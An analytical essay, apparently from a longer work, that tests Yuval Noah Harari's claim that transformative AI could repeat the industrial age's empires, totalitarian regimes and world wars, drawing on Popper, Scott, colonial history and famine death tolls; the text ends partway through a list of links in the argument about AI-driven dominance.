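# Could the arrival of transformative AI repeat the empires, totalitarian regimes and world wars of the industrial age?

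## The argument, and the twentieth-century record behind it

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring disasters like those that came with industrial technology: colonial empires, communist and fascist dictatorships, and two world wars. He made the argument briefly in a 2023 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, about 17 minutes in). He was responding to the common reassurance that people had similar fears about lost jobs and bad actors with the printing press, the radio and the Industrial Revolution, and that each time the fears faded and things turned out fine. Harari agrees that "in the end it's okay", but objects that societies learn to use a big new technology by experiment, and that failed experiments along the way can kill hundreds of millions of people.

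His main example is industrialisation, the shift from about 1760 onward to machine production, fossil energy, railways and mass manufacture. Harari argues that nobody knew in advance how to build an industrial society. Some states built empires to control raw materials and markets. Communists tried other approaches, as did fascists and Nazis, who also used industry to exterminate minorities. Harari calls all of these "failed experiments", meaning ways of organising society around a new technology that are tried at scale, do great harm and are later abandoned. He told Fridman that similar experiments with AI and bioengineering could again kill hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps wipe out the species.

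He added that people alive today descend from those who survived, so they look back and conclude that everything turned out fine, while the people for whom it did not "are just not here". This is a fair point against the reassurance. Any generation able to ask the question must have survived, so its survival is poor evidence that the danger was low, though this does not show that the danger was high.

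Harari repeated the argument more sharply at a London technology festival that September. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, reports him saying that it took "a century, a century and a half" of failed experiments to get industrial society roughly right, and that humanity might not survive the process this time. Harari has also given the twentieth century a C-minus for its use of industrial technology, just enough to pass, and said that a harder exam is coming.

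### How *Nexus* develops it

*Nexus* (2024), Harari's history of information networks, expands the remark into a longer argument. Much of the argument depends on his claim that new technology often leads to disaster because "it takes time for humans to learn how to use it wisely", not because the technology is bad in itself. The quotation comes from *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a reader's collection of excerpts.

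The book applies this to empire first. Unlike agrarian societies, which could largely feed and supply themselves, industrial societies depended on foreign markets and raw materials, and imperialists concluded that only an empire could secure them. In the review *Democrats vs dictators*, Gibson (2024) quotes Harari's verdict that "more than a century of misery" passed before most people saw that empire was a terrible idea and that there were better ways to get materials and markets. So Harari treats industrial empire as a mistake rather than a necessity, which means people could in principle avoid repeating it with AI.

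Harari's *Nexus* explains the twentieth-century dictatorships somewhat differently. Harari retells Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom and cannot stop it, but he rejects the usual moral about individual pride. He writes that power comes from cooperation between large numbers of people, so its abuse has to come from the way people cooperate. He counts Nazism and Stalinism as cases of "mass insanity". Robinson's 2026 review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, quotes him describing the two regimes as powerful networks held together by "exceptionally deluded ideas".

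These two explanations fit together only loosely. If the trouble was unfamiliar machinery, time and practice should cure it, whereas shared delusion can occur with old technology as well as new, and industry would only have made the results larger. Harari links the two through the European witch hunts, which he connects to the surge in printing after the fifteenth century and which, as Gibson recounts, lasted more than two centuries. Still, someone could fully accept the account of delusion and doubt that industrialisation had much to do with it.

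In the ninth chapter of *Nexus*, according to SuperSummary's study guide, Harari says that industrial technology caused upheaval before its benefits became clear, often in the form of imperialism, wars and ecological damage. He says that learning to manage AI may take societies through similar trouble with greater consequences. Democracies coped with earlier technologies because they could notice and correct their own errors, but he fears that AI develops too fast for this self-correction to keep up.

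*AI futures* (2026), a blog post that discusses Harari's book, also looks to earlier technologies for parallels. It points to the massive pollution that industrial technology made possible, and says that innovations in military technology enabled colonialism and world wars. Other readers are critical of Harari's history. The historian Niall Ferguson called the world history in Harari's earlier bestseller *Sapiens* "potted" and concluded that readers had bought it for the doom-mongering. Gibson notes that several experts disputed facts in *Sapiens* and that some of this material returns in *Nexus*. These criticisms don't refute the argument about industry, but they are a good reason to check each step against evidence from people other than Harari.

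### How large a change the comparison assumes

Transformative AI here means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed this definition in 2016. Other writers use the term more loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) lists four definitions. One requires only "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Another requires AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is a much less demanding standard.

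They also separate three claims that people easily run together:

- AI could have an extreme effect on one domain, as nuclear weapons did on war without ever becoming widely useful in the economy.
- AI could become a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of the economy and that keeps improving, like steam or electricity.
- AI could change civilisation as thoroughly as the industrial revolution did.

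Electricity clearly meets the second description, but by their account it does not meet the third on its own. To show the difference, they plot average world output and war-making capacity over four thousand years. Both lines turn sharply upward with the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic scale, which flattens such turns. No single later technology had so broad an effect.

Harari's argument depends on the third claim, or something close to it. If AI turns out to matter about as much as the telephone, the industrial record gives little reason to expect new empires. The war-making curve is the more relevant of the two to his argument because it measures the kind of power that states used against one another and their colonies.

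### From the steam engine to 1991

The early dates below follow the periods that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone take from the economist Robert Ayres. The political events are the ones Harari's argument relies on.

- **1769–1800:** James Watt patents an improved steam engine, and British industry begins to move from water power to coal.
- **1825–1850:** Steam drives textile mills and railways.
- **1860–1900:** Steel, electric motors, telephones and the internal combustion engine arrive. European states divide most of Africa among themselves. In 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium founds the Congo Free State and rules it as his own.
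- **1914–1918:** The First World War. In 1917 the Bolsheviks take power in Russia.
- **1922–1933:** Mussolini takes power in Italy in 1922. Stalin starts the first five-year plan for Soviet industry in 1928, and famine follows in 1932–33. Hitler becomes German chancellor in 1933.
- **1939–1945:** The Second World War and the Holocaust. The United States drops two nuclear bombs on Japan.
- **1947–1975:** Decolonisation. India becomes independent in 1947, the Belgian Congo in 1960, and Portugal's African colonies by 1975. China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise at speed, starts in 1958 and ends in famine.
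- **1991:** The Soviet Union dissolves.

The worst of this came late, with the First World War breaking out 145 years after Watt's patent. Diffusion took up much of that time. This is the spread of a technology from invention into ordinary use by firms, armies and governments. The dangerous period could therefore come long after the invention.

Empire fits the sequence less well, because Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands built overseas empires long before anyone had a useful steam engine. Harari acknowledges this in the passage Gibson quotes, where the early conquerors come with sailing ships, horses and gunpowder, and the later ones with steamships, locomotives and machine guns. Industry can therefore explain, at most, why the later empires reached so far and what their rulers wanted from them, but not why empires exist.

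### The human cost

The Great Leap Forward is the episode that comes closest to Harari's description, because rapid industrialisation was its declared purpose. *Aftershock*, a study of company executives who lived through the resulting famine, explains how it happened. Officials were told to focus on industry instead of agriculture, and they moved large numbers of rural workers out of farming. Farmers had to meet the state's grain quota before they could keep any food for themselves. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state raised its demands to match, and people in the countryside starved. In Anhui province the official death rate rose from 0.91% in 1957 to 6.86% in 1960. According to *Epigenetic legacy of early-life undernutrition*, a paper on the famine's later effects on health, grain output fell by more than a quarter at the worst point.

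Estimates of the death toll vary widely. *Aftershock* lists 23, 27 and 29.5 million from three earlier studies. *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*, a medical paper, gives 16 to 30 million, and *Epigenetic legacy of early-life undernutrition* gives more than 30 million. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* describes the number as contested and about 30 million as the most commonly mentioned figure. All four papers take their totals from other researchers, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. The historian Frank Dikötter has argued for at least 45 million.

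The Soviet famine of 1932–33 also came out of a drive to industrialise. The state meant to use grain from collective farms to feed industrial workers and pay for part of the drive. *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* ties the Ukrainian deaths, close to 4 million, to the confiscation of food after farmers resisted collectivisation. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* cites demographers' estimates for Ukraine, including 2.6 and 3.9 million. Some much higher figures also count births the famine prevented, and others cover the whole Soviet Union, where many Kazakhs and Russians also died.

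There is no agreed death toll for colonial rule as a whole. The Congo Free State is an extreme case. Leopold's officials and the companies that held his concessions forced people to collect rubber and ivory, and they enforced the quotas with killings, mutilation and the burning of villages. Epidemics and hunger followed. Estimates of the fall in population between 1885 and 1908 range from 1.2 million to 10 million, mostly because nobody had taken a census beforehand. A fall in population also includes people who fled and children never born, as well as people who died.

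| Episode | Estimated deaths | Basis, and what is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | 1.2–10 million (fall in population) | No census at the start; includes lost births and flight |
| First World War | 15–22 million | General histories; they differ on civilian hunger and disease |
| Second World War | 60–85 million | General histories; *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes* gives 80 million |
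| The Holocaust (already in the row above) | About 6 million Jews | General histories; little dispute |
| Soviet famine, 1932–33 | 5–9 million, of whom 2.6–4 million in Ukraine | General histories for the total; *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* and *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* for Ukraine |
| Great Leap Forward famine, 1959–61 | 16–45 million, most often about 30 million | *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?*, *Aftershock* and *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*; Dikötter for the top of the range |

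The Second World War's total already includes the deaths in the Holocaust row and those from the wartime famines in Leningrad and the Netherlands, so adding them separately would count them twice. Hunger also makes the First World War's total uncertain. *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* attributes 200,000 deaths in what is now Lebanon, Syria and Israel to an Allied blockade, Ottoman food seizures and locusts, and a narrow count of war deaths could easily miss them.

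The remaining rows add up to between just under 100 million and about 170 million. Harari's "hundreds of millions" is therefore high for these episodes, though other colonial famines, civil wars and political purges would raise the total. The version that Taylor reports, in which the experiments took "the lives of billions of people", cannot be right, because the world had about 1.6 billion inhabitants in 1900.

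The argument survives the correction, since a hundred million deaths is enough to support it. A bigger gap is that a death toll measures how bad an episode was, not how much of it industry caused. That link is close for the Great Leap Forward but much harder to establish for the origins of the First World War.

### The argument in premises

Harari has never laid the argument out step by step, but a reasonable reconstruction has four premises. Empire here means one state's lasting rule or domination of other peoples, whether through conquest or through economic and military dependence. Totalitarianism means rule that tries to control all of public and private life through one party, ideology, surveillance and terror.

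1. Industrial technology opened new ways to organise society and gave states new power.
2. It was among the causes of empire, totalitarianism and world war.
3. Transformative AI is like industrial technology in the respects that mattered.
4. Societies will not learn to use AI well quickly enough to avoid harmful trials of their own.

*Conclusion:* a repeat of such disasters is a serious risk, and it could be worse than the original.

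Few people would dispute premise 1. Premise 2 is deliberately weaker than Harari's own wording, in which the Industrial Revolution was "driving" European imperialism. "Among the causes" allows that nationalism, economic depression, ideology and the choices of particular leaders also contributed. But the argument now depends on how large industry's share was. If it was small, the arrival of an equally large new technology is little evidence that the disasters will return.

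Harari's own claims make premise 3 harder to defend. He told the London audience that AI is "fundamentally different from anything we've seen in history" because it can make decisions, but in the same talk he used the industrial record to predict what will happen. He can hold both views only if the differences mostly make things worse. If AI instead helped governments spot their own mistakes, for example, that difference would weaken the comparison.

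Premise 4 is a forecast about how fast AI will change and how fast people will adapt. Harari argues that human beings are very adaptable but need time, and that AI will change too fast to allow it. On the other side, today's governments can study an earlier industrial revolution, which nineteenth-century governments could not. Much also depends on correctives, meaning anything that stops or reverses a harmful way of organising society, such as elections, strikes, revolt or defeat by outsiders.

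The claim in the conclusion that things "could be worse" needs separate support. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Harari offers the general rule that a more powerful technology makes both the good and the bad outcomes larger. Robinson picks out a more specific fear from *Nexus*, that although the Nazi and Stalinist systems eventually failed, a totalitarian regime built on AI might prevent anyone from exposing what it does. That would be lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse.

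This argument is not a proof, and its conclusion does not require certainty about any premise. Suppose someone grants premise 1, gives each of the other three a 70% chance of being true, and treats them as independent. The chance that all three are true is then about 34%. That is less likely than not, but it is still a serious risk when the harm could be on the scale shown in the table above. Rejecting the argument would not show that AI is safe, because AI could do great harm in ways that have no industrial precedent.

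The four main responses to this argument differ in which premises they accept. Those who think a repeat likely accept all of them, and often see it starting already in the lead that a few countries have in AI, as Harari does in The Week's *'India can't afford to leave AI to Chinese or Americans'* (2025). Those who expect gradual adaptation reject premise 4, because they think firms, courts and voters will absorb AI over decades, much as they absorbed electricity, and will correct mistakes along the way. Those who blame the disasters on nationalism, depression and particular leaders reject premise 2, and see no reason why a new technology should cause a repeat. Those who find the comparison too mild reject premise 3. They argue, as Harari himself did at Davos in January 2026 (Digital Watch, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026), that every industrial machine was a tool in human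 hands, whereas AI is an agent that can learn and decide for itself.

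## What it means to call empire, communism and fascism failed experiments

By assuming that societies will not learn to use AI well quickly enough, Harari treats the industrial disasters as failures of learning. He loosely calls them "experiments". "We tend to make big mistakes, we experiment", he told the London festival, as Taylor reported in Fortune (2023). But a mistake is not the same as an experiment, and some of the worst episodes of the industrial age may have been neither. The difference matters because what would stop a mistaken plan might not stop a ruler who simply wants power.

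He repeated the argument on a Davos panel on 20 January 2026 (Digital Watch transcript, *Next Phase of Intelligence*, 2026). He called European imperialism "one experiment" in how to build an industrial society, and said that Bolsheviks and Nazis believed only a totalitarian system could control the power of industry.

### What an experiment needs

An experiment needs a question, a trial that could help answer it, someone who observes the result, and the ability to stop if the result is bad. Harari gives the question and the trials, but says less about whether anyone observed the results or could have stopped the trials.

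Factory electrification meets all four conditions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, describe it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), drawing on work by Paul David. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Productivity rose once owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers, which took experimentation across many industries. An owner who chose a bad layout lost money and could change it, and competitors could copy a good one.

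Other kinds of harm can look like failed experiments afterwards:

- An accident, such as a boiler explosion, happens when something fails in a way that nobody intended.
- A power grab hurts other people while its authors get what they wanted, so they have no reason to call it a failure.
- A by-product, such as the smoke over industrial cities, comes out of many separate decisions without anyone choosing it.

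### Popper on plans too large to learn from

The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper tried to explain why people learn so little from some attempts to remake society in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1944) and *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he called his "war effort". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he contrasted two ways of reforming a society. Utopian social engineering tries to remodel the whole of society from a blueprint. Piecemeal social engineering changes one institution at a time to deal with a definite problem, such as unemployment, and then adjusts it in light of the results.

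Popper thought the utopian kind could not work as an experiment. Society is so complicated that any large change has effects nobody foresaw. Planners who change many institutions at once cannot tell which change caused which effect, so they start to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning". When people don't behave as the blueprint requires, the planners try to remake them, which takes enormous power. A government with that much power tends to silence its critics, and so loses the information it needs to notice its mistakes. Planners who believe history is moving toward their goal also find it easy to excuse the suffering their plans cause.

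Popper said that nobody could have the knowledge for large-scale planning because nobody had enough experience of it. In *The Open Society as an Enemy*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) points out that this leaves open the possibility of getting the knowledge by trying. Alexander replies that the Soviet Union did try, in a kind of natural experiment, and failed. Planners set the number of coffins from forecasts of deaths, and workshops had to make the full number even if fewer people died. Planners also judged success by the quantity of raw materials used, so chandeliers became heavy enough to threaten the ceilings. Outsiders could learn from this, although the Soviet citizens who suffered the consequences had never agreed to take part.

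Alexander's other objection is that Popper leaves out a middle course between fixing problems one at a time and rebuilding everything. Some problems are so entangled that solving one makes another worse, so reformers have to consider several together. Reformers who make only small improvements can get stuck, like a climber who only ever steps uphill and ends up on a low peak. AI could well create problems of this kind, for example if a change in paid work upset taxation, welfare and schooling at the same time.

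Popper's distinction is also easier to apply in hindsight. When he wrote the two books, he regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this partly to his belief that the Russian revolution was progressive, and adds that the full horrors were not yet widely known. People living through a utopian experiment with AI might misjudge it in the same way.

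### Scott's four conditions

The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), asks why so many well-intended plans ended in catastrophe. His cases include Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He argues that a full-scale disaster needs four things together:

1. The state makes society "legible", meaning simple enough to record and manage from the centre, with tools such as permanent surnames, land registers and population lists.
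2. Officials hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an uncritical confidence that science and technology allow them to redesign society rationally.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to force the design on people.
4. Civil society, meaning organised life outside the state, is too weak to resist.

The first two are not dangerous on their own. Governments need population lists for public health and welfare, though they can also use them to round people up. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott says that high modernism had left-wing and right-wing versions, and his list of believers includes Lenin, Trotsky, Robert McNamara and Jean Monnet. In parliamentary countries, where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens, the same ideology could lead to useful reform.

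Scott thinks the plans failed because every working farm or city depends on practical knowledge and informal arrangements that no plan contains. He gives the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt production by following the official rules exactly.

Scott's account also bears on premise 2, the claim that industry was among the causes of the disasters. He describes high modernism as a by-product of unprecedented progress in science and industry, and says it peaked in the economic mobilisation of the First World War. So industry supplied much of high modernism's confidence. But authoritarian states grew mostly out of war, revolution and depression, which also weakened civil society, and a country can suffer any of these without a new technology. If AI gave governments better records and a similar confidence, Scott's theory would predict disaster only where the state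 was also authoritarian and civil society too weak to resist it.

### Collectivisation, the Congo and July 1914

| Case | Was there a question? | Did anyone observe the results? | Could anyone stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet collectivisation, from 1929 | Yes: could large collective farms feed the cities and help pay for industry? | Yes, but officials who reported failure put themselves in danger | Stalin could, and he retreated briefly in 1930 |
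| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Only how much rubber and ivory the territory could yield | Yes, including missionaries and diplomats | Leopold could, but carrying on was profitable |
| July 1914 | No | Governments followed events day by day | Several governments could, but each feared holding back alone |

Soviet collectivisation, in which the state merged peasant holdings into collective farms, fits Harari's description best. It had a theory behind it and meets Scott's four conditions. The state also aimed to create a "New Soviet Man", much as Popper would have predicted. Stalin had the chance to learn from the results. In March 1930 he blamed local officials for going too far, and peasants left the collective farms in huge numbers, but the state soon resumed the drive. The government did not want to know how the experiment had turned out. When the 1937 census found far fewer people than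 the leadership expected, the government suppressed the results and arrested leading statisticians.

Soviet collectivisation was partly a power grab. It reduced food production, but it gave the state the control over the harvest and the peasants that Stalin also wanted. The collective farms lasted until the end of the Soviet Union, so this failed experiment took about sixty years to abandon.

Leopold's rule in the Congo fits the idea of a failed experiment much less well, because he was not trying to find out how to organise an industrial society. New uses for rubber, especially tyres, made the territory profitable, and violence kept the cost of collecting the rubber low. By his own standards the scheme worked until an international campaign helped force him to hand the colony to Belgium in 1908. The campaigners succeeded by giving other people a reason to act against Leopold, who had little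 to learn from them about how his agents got the rubber.

Other parts of empire come closer to Harari's meaning. Politicians acted on the belief that an industrial country needed colonies, which was an economic claim that could be wrong. Scott writes that late colonial governments aspired to social engineering and could sometimes override popular opposition, so some of their schemes belong in the same category as collectivisation.

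The First World War began as a crisis or a gamble, not as a test of a way of organising society. In July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, leaders in several capitals made a series of decisions that led to a war far more destructive than most of them expected. Historians still disagree about whether it was a crisis or a gamble because they disagree about how much of the risk Germany and Austria-Hungary knowingly accepted.

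Fascism, too, resembles an experiment in part, because Mussolini and Hitler both claimed to have found a new way to run an industrial nation. But Hitler also aimed to conquer eastern Europe and murder the Jews, and a better understanding of industrial society would have helped the Nazis do both.

### What follows if only some were experiments

Better knowledge helps prevent harm caused by mistaken beliefs. A government that knew collective farms would produce less food might not have forced peasants into them, and one that knew it could buy raw materials would have had less reason to conquer. The same knowledge would not have restrained Leopold. In a crisis like July 1914, leaders can understand that a war would be ruinous and still fail to avoid it, because none of them trusts the others to hold back.

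Premise 4 therefore covers only part of the danger. The argument for a repeat still holds, because AI could make domination easier even if everyone learned to use it quickly. But while research and small trials can correct a mistaken belief, stopping deliberate domination takes opponents with enough power to resist. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a related point on the same Davos panel. Even if engineers knew how to build really safe systems, he said, "lots of bad things" could happen "because humans are humans", so societies need safeguards of their own as well as technical ones.

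### Self-correcting mechanisms

Harari's remedy is what he calls a self-correcting mechanism, a way for a society to find and fix its mistakes. He told the Davos audience that he did not know how to build one for AI, but that the key question was how to make sure "if we get the answer wrong, we'll have a second chance".

Harari had explained the idea in a 2024 interview with Nathan Gardels, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. Elections are the simplest example, because voters give someone power for a limited term and can then choose differently. But a ruler who controls the courts and the press can keep holding elections and winning them, so a democracy needs several independent mechanisms, so that some still work if the government takes control of others. The Soviet Union sent information to a centre that could not process it quickly enough, and nobody could correct the centre's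 bad decisions. Harari grants that AI might handle the information better, but he expects it to make terrible mistakes too, and a dictatorship would still have no way to correct them.

These mechanisms can work against power grabs as well as mistakes, because voters can remove a ruler without persuading him that he was wrong. Popper valued democracy for much the same reason, as a way to get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. But self-correction at home does not always protect people abroad. Belgium had an elected parliament while its king ruled the Congo, but the Congolese could not vote for it. Britain and France went to war in 1914 despite having elections and a lively press.

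### What nobody can test in advance

At Davos Harari also explained why he expects mistakes. He said that engineers can test a steam engine for accidents, but they cannot test its geopolitical or cultural effects in a laboratory. He compared the present to 1834 or 1835, a few years after the Liverpool and Manchester railway opened, when a sceptic could still say that railways had changed nothing. He used "long-term" to mean about 200 years. He thought that the effects of AI systems already in use would keep unfolding even if all progress stopped that day. In his other Davos session, which the World Economic Forum published as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he called raising children who might interact mostly with AI "the biggest and scariest psychological experiment in history".

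He is too generous about accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in the tests and was useless as early warning. Bengio warned on the panel that AI that keeps learning after release could change so much that its earlier safety tests no longer apply.

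Harari's argument is stronger for political effects, although some evidence of these arrives early. He said that the primitive algorithms behind social media had done great damage within ten years, though he admitted that they were not the only cause. A pilot program in one court or school district can reveal local effects, but not what happens when rival states all adopt the same technology, which is closer to the kind of effect that mattered in 1914.

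Harari's claim that people have no time to adapt to AI is in some tension with his claim that its consequences will take centuries to appear. Both can be true if the technology changes quickly and the evidence about it comes slowly. In that case, a society could commit itself to a bad arrangement long before anyone could show that it was bad. Eric Xing, another AI researcher on the panel, was more relaxed. He compared living with AI to living with a virus, where there are "some casualties" but society comes out stronger. Harari set out to answer this reassurance, which holds only if the casualties stay limited and the survivors remain free to change course.

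### Whether early preparation is futile

Narayanan and Kapoor write that at the dawn of the first Industrial Revolution it "would have been useful" to imagine the coming industrial society and prepare for it, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They apply the same rule to AI, and they see no need to plan for a world beyond the advanced but controllable systems they describe.

The law professor Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, draws the stronger conclusion from the passage that safety laws targeting superintelligence now would address the wrong problems. He adds that the argument applies only to laws they see as overly aggressive, and still allows rules about present harms such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

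The narrow claim is sound, since nobody in 1800 could have written sensible rules for broadcasting. But Parliament did not have to foresee electricity to protect children in textile mills, and Britain still had no factory law with professional inspectors until 1833. Courts and newspapers that could stand up to a government would have been useful whatever machines came next. None of Scott's four conditions involves a particular machine, so a society could have guarded against the third and fourth without forecasting technology.

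Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend is preparation of this general kind, under the name of resilience. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises it under four headings:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that defences require
- measures that help however AI develops
- measures that assume AI stays under human control

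Only the last depends heavily on their forecast.

Their advice to leave the more distant future for later is harder to defend. They expect to be able to reconsider once their scenario has arrived, because they reject a "fast takeoff", a sudden jump to far more capable AI. If they are wrong about that, they may reconsider too late. They also expect that societies "probably will not (and should not)" let experiments on people and organisations scale rapidly for AI development. The Soviet and Chinese governments tested their farming theories on entire countries, so that expectation is safest where citizens can refuse.

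Ohm objects instead that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and say too little about how AI will strengthen people who are already too powerful, including the few investors who stand to profit from it. His worry is closer to what happened in the Congo than to collectivisation, because someone who profits from a harmful arrangement has no reason to treat it as a failed experiment.

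## Empire, from industrial conquest to dominance by the countries that lead in AI

Leopold's profits in the Congo depended on steamboats, which took his agents upriver and brought the rubber down. From 1898 they also depended on a railway that bypassed the rapids between the interior and the sea. But he had wanted a colony long before demand for tyres made the Congo profitable, so industry gave him the means more than the motive. The comparison with AI depends partly on whether this was true of industrial empires in general, because a technology that makes conquest easier poses a different danger from one that makes countries want it more.

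### How industry made conquest cheaper

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the American historian Daniel Headrick complained that historians had written at length about why Europeans wanted colonies but very little about how they were able to take so many so quickly. He credited a handful of industrial products that made conquest cheaper and less deadly for Europeans.

Steamships could carry guns up rivers, against the current and without wind. In 1842 British steamers towed warships up the Yangtze to the point where the Grand Canal carried grain north to Beijing, and the Chinese government made peace within weeks. Quinine, which protects against malaria, opened tropical Africa to Europeans. British soldiers in Sierra Leone died at a rate of nearly 50% a year between 1817 and 1836, mostly from disease, according to the historian Philip Curtin. In 1854 the steamer *Pleiad* went up the Niger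 with a crew who took quinine daily, and none of the Europeans on board died.

The telegraph made distant colonies easier to govern. In the 1830s a letter from London took five to eight months to reach India, and by the 1870s a telegram could arrive in about five hours. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns made battles very one-sided. At Omdurman in 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army killed more than 10,000 Sudanese fighters and lost about 50 men. European states held roughly a tenth of Africa in the 1870s and about nine tenths by 1914.

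These tools gave an advantage only over people who lacked them. Ethiopia's emperor Menelik II bought modern rifles and artillery in large numbers and destroyed an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. The colonial powers had already recognized this problem, and at a conference in Brussels in 1890 they agreed to restrict sales of modern firearms across most of tropical Africa. The agreement is a distant precedent for today's export controls on AI chips.

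Europeans had also conquered a great deal before they industrialized. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), cites an estimate that they controlled 35% of the world's land by 1800 and 84% by 1914. He explains the earlier conquests by a kind of tournament among European rulers, who fought one another almost constantly, could raise large sums for war, and copied each other's improvements in guns, ships and fortifications. Centuries of this competition gave them better gunpowder weapons than rulers elsewhere, who fought less often or faced enemies against whom guns were of little use. Hoffman argues that Europe's military lead came before its economic lead, and that industry then multiplied the military lead.

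### Whether empire paid

The best-known economic theory of the motive for empire comes from the English journalist J. A. Hobson. In *Imperialism* (1902) he argued that British workers earned too little to buy what industry could make, while the rich saved more than they could profitably invest at home. Investors looked abroad for better returns and pressed the government to protect their money with soldiers. Hobson thought higher wages and taxes on the rich would remove this pressure. Lenin, writing in 1916, adopted much of this analysis but rejected his remedy. He argued that monopolies and banks now controlled capitalism, that they had to export capital and divide up the world, and that they would fight to redivide it once all of it had been claimed.

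The flow of money fits both theories badly. Most British overseas investment went to independent countries, above all the United States, and to self-governing colonies such as Canada and Australia. The African territories that Britain took after 1880 attracted little of it. Russia and Italy built empires while importing capital.

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter argued almost the opposite in a 1919 essay. He saw imperialism as a leftover from older societies, in which a warrior class had kept its position by fighting and went on seeking conquests after they no longer served a purpose. Capitalism, in his view, made people less warlike, because merchants and workers lose from war. His theory explains why aristocrats and officers were prominent in colonial affairs, but it makes it harder to understand why many businessmen were enthusiastic.

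Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tested whether empire paid in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), using the accounts of hundreds of British companies from 1860 to 1912. Investments in the empire earned more than investments at home until about the mid-1880s, and less afterwards. British taxpayers paid most of the cost of defending the colonies, while the gains went to a smaller and richer group of shareholders. The historian Avner Offer objected that Davis and Huttenback had overstated the defence burden, and that the empire supplied Britain with soldiers and food in return during the First World War.

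If Davis and Huttenback are roughly right, Harari's claim that empire was a mistake holds for Britain as a whole but not for the people who profited from it. Economists since Adam Smith had warned that colonies cost more than they brought in. So a country could know that dominating others was a bad bargain and still do it, if the people who benefited had enough influence and others paid.

### Trains and the conquest of India

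Harari gave his most specific historical example in his 2025 interview with The Week in Mumbai, where he compared ignoring AI to ignoring trains in the nineteenth century. In his telling, Indians said they had other problems to deal with, "and then the British conquered India, because they had this technology that you didn't".

The dates rule this out.

- **1757:** The East India Company defeats the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, twelve years before Watt's patent.
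- **1765:** The Mughal emperor grants the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.
- **1818:** The Company defeats the Marathas, the last Indian power that could have rivalled it across most of the subcontinent.
- **1849:** It annexes Punjab.
- **1853:** India's first passenger railway opens, with 21 miles of track from Bombay to Thane.

The Company won at Plassey largely because the enemy commander Mir Jafar had agreed in advance to change sides. Bengal's taxes then paid for an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers, and Indian bankers lent the Company money. Its opponents were not simply technologically backward. Paul Bairoch estimated that India produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1750, and both the Marathas and the Sikhs fielded modern artillery and infantry trained by European officers. Steady revenue and the rivalries among Indian states helped the Company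 more than technology did.

Harari's claim is partly right. Steamers moved troops and supplies in the later campaigns. Telegraph messages warned British garrisons during the uprising of 1857. Railways later helped some 70,000 British soldiers and about twice as many Indian soldiers hold a country of more than 250 million people. Machine-made cloth from Lancashire took much of the Indian market and ruined many weavers. Industry made British rule in India cheaper to maintain and more damaging to Indian manufacturing, but it did not bring the British to power there.

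Sub-Saharan Africa and China fit Harari's argument far better than India does. For premise 2, that industry was among the causes of the disasters, there is good evidence that industry supplied the means for conquest but only weak evidence that it supplied the motive. India is still a useful case for thinking about AI because its conqueror was a private company that gained control of a rich country's revenue before most people there could see where this would lead.

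### Harari's warning about AI

In a 2024 interview for the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*, Harari said that very few countries lead in AI and that this could become "a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, on steroids". In the nineteenth century, he said, the first countries to industrialise, Britain and then the United States, Japan and Russia, conquered or dominated the entire world within a few decades. He invited readers to multiply the effect of steam and the telegraph on equality by ten, a hundred or a thousand. He told *The Week* that if India leaves AI to the Chinese and the Americans, they will dominate India "in 10 years".

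The multiplication is rhetorical and isn't based on an estimate. His list of early industrial powers also points to an exception, Japan, which had no steam-powered industry when American warships arrived in 1853 but had defeated Russia by 1905. Japan copied quickly and became an imperial power itself, which suggests that countries that start far behind can catch up, but also that they may then conquer others.

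The argument has several links, and each could fail separately:

1. A lead in AI models and computing power becomes an economic lead.
2. Wealth, or AI itself, gives the leader a military lead.
3. Other countries come to depend on the leader, or lose the ability to resist it.
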